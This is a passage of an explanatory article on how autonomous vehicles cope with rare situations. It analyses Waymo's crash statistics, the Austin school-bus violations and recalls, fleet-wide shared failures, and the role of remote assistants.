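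Waymo uses vision-language models for scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but does not rely on their judgement alone. A separate system in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision. This protects against a bad plan, but if the sensors or networks fail to detect a person, both the plan and the check could still fail to account for that person.

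### Response time

Reasoning in words takes time because a language model generates one token after another. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how Alpamayo generates its explanation before its path. The explanations are therefore short. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that those of Alpamayo-R1 average 17.4 tokens. The four-step chain for the fallen motorcyclist would be several times as long.

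In road tests, *Alpamayo-R1* took 99 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a path. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in that time, which is fast enough for most situations. But in Seo and Joa's simulations, the model produced a new path only every 2.5 seconds, in which the same car would travel 34 metres. If a motorcyclist fell just after an update, the path would not change in response until the next one.

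Larger models make the delay harder to avoid. In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion parameters. The announcement, *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (NVIDIA, 2026), does not compare the model's driving with and without reasoning. NVIDIA recommends using the model as a teacher for smaller ones that can run in a car. Hao also expects large reasoning models to teach smaller models rather than run in vehicles themselves.

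This solution brings back some of the need for examples. The small model learns from the large model's answers to particular clips, so if no clip shows a fallen motorcyclist, it has no answer to copy. Engineers can generate some of the missing scenes. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, used Gemini to edit the paths of nearby vehicles to make them more dangerous. For scenes that are still missing, the small model has to generalise from the large model's answers to similar scenes, and how well it does so again depends on the number and variety of those scenes.

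## What driverless fleets show about rare situations

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without having been trained on every rare situation, so their record shows how much harm these gaps in training cause. On city streets, the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet in the 2025–26 school year they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, even after Waymo had reported a fix.

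### Waymo's crash record

On its safety page, Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

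The Waymo counts come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They include crashes that other drivers caused. For the human figures, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

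NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury count to allow for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction in the other two rows, which probably makes its cars look worse by comparison. But the human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would show a smaller reduction.

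Three crashes are too few for a precise estimate of the most severe harm. A count of three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo relies on police reports to decide which crashes were serious, and lists a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would lower the estimated reduction to 90%.

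Results for single cities are even weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no such crashes, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have had a 15% chance of avoiding any. The first row of the table also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't establish how the cars compare on deaths alone, and even 271 million miles is a short distance for comparing death rates.

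The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports, then judged from each crash's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. According to Smart Cities Dive, this is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

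The reduction was 68% for all these crashes and 81% for those with injuries. With only 64 crashes, the overall reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, even if the researchers judged every report correctly. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample there was small.

IIHS also concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

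Two independent sources report that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on the streets where the cars operate. Some evidence also suggests that gaps in training have caused few of the worst crashes. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault came from a mechanical failure.

But crash statistics leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault that made its cars pass school buses, so those incidents aren't counted in the table.

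### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. The Austin school district's 519 buses carry cameras to film vehicles that fail to stop. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district has videos of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, dating from the first week of classes in August 2025.

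NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a similar incident in Atlanta. According to the agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed close to children leaving the bus and turned left across the front of it.

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that it had updated the software, although the update did not reach every car until 17 November. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's letter, though some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

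That excuse no longer applied on 1 December, when another Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students. The bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours. The district's transport director said "another two or three violations" followed.

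On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. The remedy was an update that the cars had already received in November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed that this update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus that was loading students on the other side of an Austin street. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

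By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, up five from the 19 it had counted by 20 November. Because of the holidays, schools were open for only about five weeks of that period. At the earlier rate, seven or eight violations would have been expected in that time, but five or fewer would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so Austin's figures do not establish whether the update helped.

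On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the November 2025 update was adequate and what caused the school bus incidents that followed it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports from the filing that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential.

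The update may still have made each encounter safer, even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the query, so incidents had more time to occur after the update. A recall query is also only a request for information, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations. For example, the first incident that Waymo itself traced to the fault led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. Schools also close for much of the summer, when fewer school buses are on the road.

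### Why the cars kept passing buses

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blames the software's logic. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and moved on to clear the path.

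If that account is right, the fault came from combining a new prediction method with an older rule about giving way. More pictures of school buses would not necessarily have helped, because the cars had already recognised the bus and stopped. Such a fault also shows why miles driven with earlier software are imperfect evidence about a new release.

But this fault cannot explain every violation. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, while the district's videos begin in August. The district's transport director said some cars did not stop at all. Violations also continued after every car received the correction.

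A shortage of suitable training examples might explain some of the rest. School buses are common, but the cars may have had few examples of flashing lights seen from the far side of a wide road or half hidden by traffic. The question the car sent to Michigan on 12 January is consistent with this, since the car had apparently not determined whether the signals were active. It is equally consistent with a rule requiring the car to get confirmation before passing any bus.

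The parking-lot session was a poor test of whether more data would help, because it involved seven buses in one place, presumably without the traffic and children of a real bus stop. In the robot-arm studies described earlier, extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped improving performance. It is also unclear whether Waymo trained on the recordings at all, or had installed the retrained software by the time of the next violations.

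Citing Wired's reporting on the session, Koopman warns that retraining on an edge case may not work. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, the single-network approach that Tesla uses, because engineers may struggle to find the data that would correct an unwanted behaviour. This explanation only partly fits Waymo, which is merging its many specialised programs into fewer, larger networks but rejects a purely end-to-end design. Waymo's recall report describes the remedy as a change in the software's priorities, along with unspecified "other enhancements", and doesn't mention retraining.

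The remote assistant's wrong answer led directly to the violation on 12 January. There is no public evidence that similar mistakes caused the others, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of any of them.

The public record therefore does not show that a lack of data caused the failures. To establish that, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses the training data contained, from which angles, and how often the cars failed per encounter before and after each change. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. The failure rate depends on the number of encounters, since twenty violations would be a rate of 1% in 2,000 encounters but 0.01% in 200,000.

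Waymo could measure the failure rate quickly, because school buses are far more common than fallen motorcyclists. If 200 cars each met one stopped bus per school day, they would have 3,000 encounters in 15 days. With no failures in those encounters, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 1,000. The Austin case therefore shows how hard it can be to correct a known fault, more than it shows an event too rare to learn.

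### Failures shared across a fleet

Every car in a fleet with the same software may make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two days when this happened. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs on freeway ramps and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

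Waymo says such errors may have happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company restricted freeway driving after each set of events. It later recalled 3,871 cars, updated their software in the second half of June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

To see why shared failures matter, suppose 100 cars pass each of 100 road closures. If every driver independently has a 1% chance of missing the signs, about one car enters each closed road. If the cars have identical software that misses the signs at one closure in 100, no cars enter 99 of the closed roads and all 100 enter the other. The total number of errors is about the same, but the second pattern could put a group of cars among construction workers on one night.

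Shared failures also weaken the statistics, because the rule of three assumes independent trials. If 100 cars pass the same closure, they provide little more information than one car. Driving safely past one closure 3,000 times does not show that a fleet can handle 3,000 different closures.

One large advantage of identical software is that a successful correction reaches every car. Waymo updated its entire driverless fleet between 16 and 29 June, faster than any authority could retrain thousands of human drivers.

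Some events affect many cars at once even when the software has no fault. Koopman gives the example of a power failure, when many cars may need help from remote assistants at the same time. Suppose each of 3,000 cars normally needs one minute of help every two hours, which keeps 25 assistants busy on average. If the traffic lights go out and each car needs a minute of help every ten minutes, the company needs 300 assistants. A team large enough for an ordinary day would leave most of those cars waiting, possibly in the way of emergency vehicles.

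### How operators limit exposure

The simplest way to avoid an unfamiliar situation is not to drive where it occurs. Waymo's cars operate only in selected areas, and the five areas in its crash comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so the cars there avoid the dangers of driving in snow without any training. The freeway restrictions worked the same way, since Waymo could stop driving on one type of road while its engineers looked for the cause.

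But restrictions cost money and reduce the service. Waymo refused the Austin district's request to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had corrected the fault. Children ride the buses during these hours, so the pause would have prevented most encounters between the cars and school buses without any new software.

Detailed maps reduce how much a car must work out for itself. Waymo describes its maps as a form of memory that lets the onboard computer concentrate on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Maps help least when the road has changed, as in a construction zone. As part of the freeway recall, Waymo therefore also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and make cars less likely to enter them.

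A car can also respond cautiously before it is certain what it is seeing. After the freeway recall, Waymo's cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Such a rule needs only a rough indication of danger, so it may work where training examples are scarce. But slowing down is not always safe, particularly on a freeway with fast traffic behind.

Waymo's cars run a separate onboard check on every planned path. It is supposed to enforce traffic laws, but it did not prevent the bus violations, and Waymo has not explained why. The check may lack the rule on school buses, or it may have received the wrong information about the lights and the stop arm. It is also an AI system, so it may have gaps of its own.

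When the software has low confidence, the car can ask a person. Koopman regards these remote assistants as an essential safety system and argues that robotaxis could not yet operate widely without them. He sets out four conditions for the arrangement to work:

- The car must know when to ask.
- The assistant must understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve the problem.
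- The company must keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, because the car usually can't detect them.

The car in the NTSB's account asked for help and still passed the bus, because the assistant's answer was wrong. In the fault that led to the school bus recall, the software decided by itself to proceed. Nothing would prompt a car to ask for help with a construction zone it failed to recognise.

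The first condition probably matters most for rare situations. Suppose a car requests help in 90% of the situations it would otherwise mishandle, and assistants answer correctly 99% of the time. The car would still mishandle 10.9% of those situations. Perfect assistants would only reduce this to 10%, because nobody reviews the cases in which the car doesn't request help when it should. Koopman points out that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases, and he considers the problem far from solved.

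### Koopman's heavy tail and Waymo's record

Koopman doubts that companies can ever train cars on enough rare situations for them to handle everything alone, because he says there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many. Besides unusual combinations such as the construction worker's stop sign, he counts local customs and events, such as drivers reserving a parking space with a chair, or people racing across a busy road from a bus just before a university class. The world also keeps changing, which creates new rare situations.

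In his view, companies have to catch enough edge cases for the public to accept the remaining risk, which need not mean catching every one. He thinks they are at least a decade from that point, if they can reach it at all.

A 95% reduction in the most serious crashes doesn't necessarily contradict him, because a fleet can beat the human average by eliminating common errors, such as running a red light or falling asleep, without having learned the rare cases. Waymo's largest gains are in familiar types of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo's cars had 15. For single-vehicle crashes with injuries, the figures were 72 and 2.

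Waymo's record puts an upper limit on the serious harm that rare situations cause on its current streets. In the harder of Koopman's two cases from 2018, the car still met a dangerous surprise about once every million miles after a billion miles of testing and repairs. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have met about 270 surprises in 271 million miles. They had three crashes with a death or serious injury, so even if surprises caused all three, at most about one surprise in 90 would have ended that way. Koopman's rate is only an illustration, but the comparison shows that a heavy tail is compatible with a low rate of serious injury.

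The crash record also reflects the whole service, including the limits on where the cars drive, the maps and the people who advise the cars. It is good evidence that this combination works on the streets in the comparison, but much weaker evidence that the networks themselves have learned to handle rare situations, because Waymo does not report how many crashes the other safeguards prevented.

Waymo's expansion will test both views. The company plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, according to reports in Claims Journal. If the cars drive as much as they do now and meet surprises at the same rate per mile, the fleet will meet five times as many each week. New cities and freeways will add kinds of surprise that the present record does not cover. To keep the number of serious crashes from growing with the fleet, Waymo would have to cut the rate per mile to about a fifth of what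 it is now.
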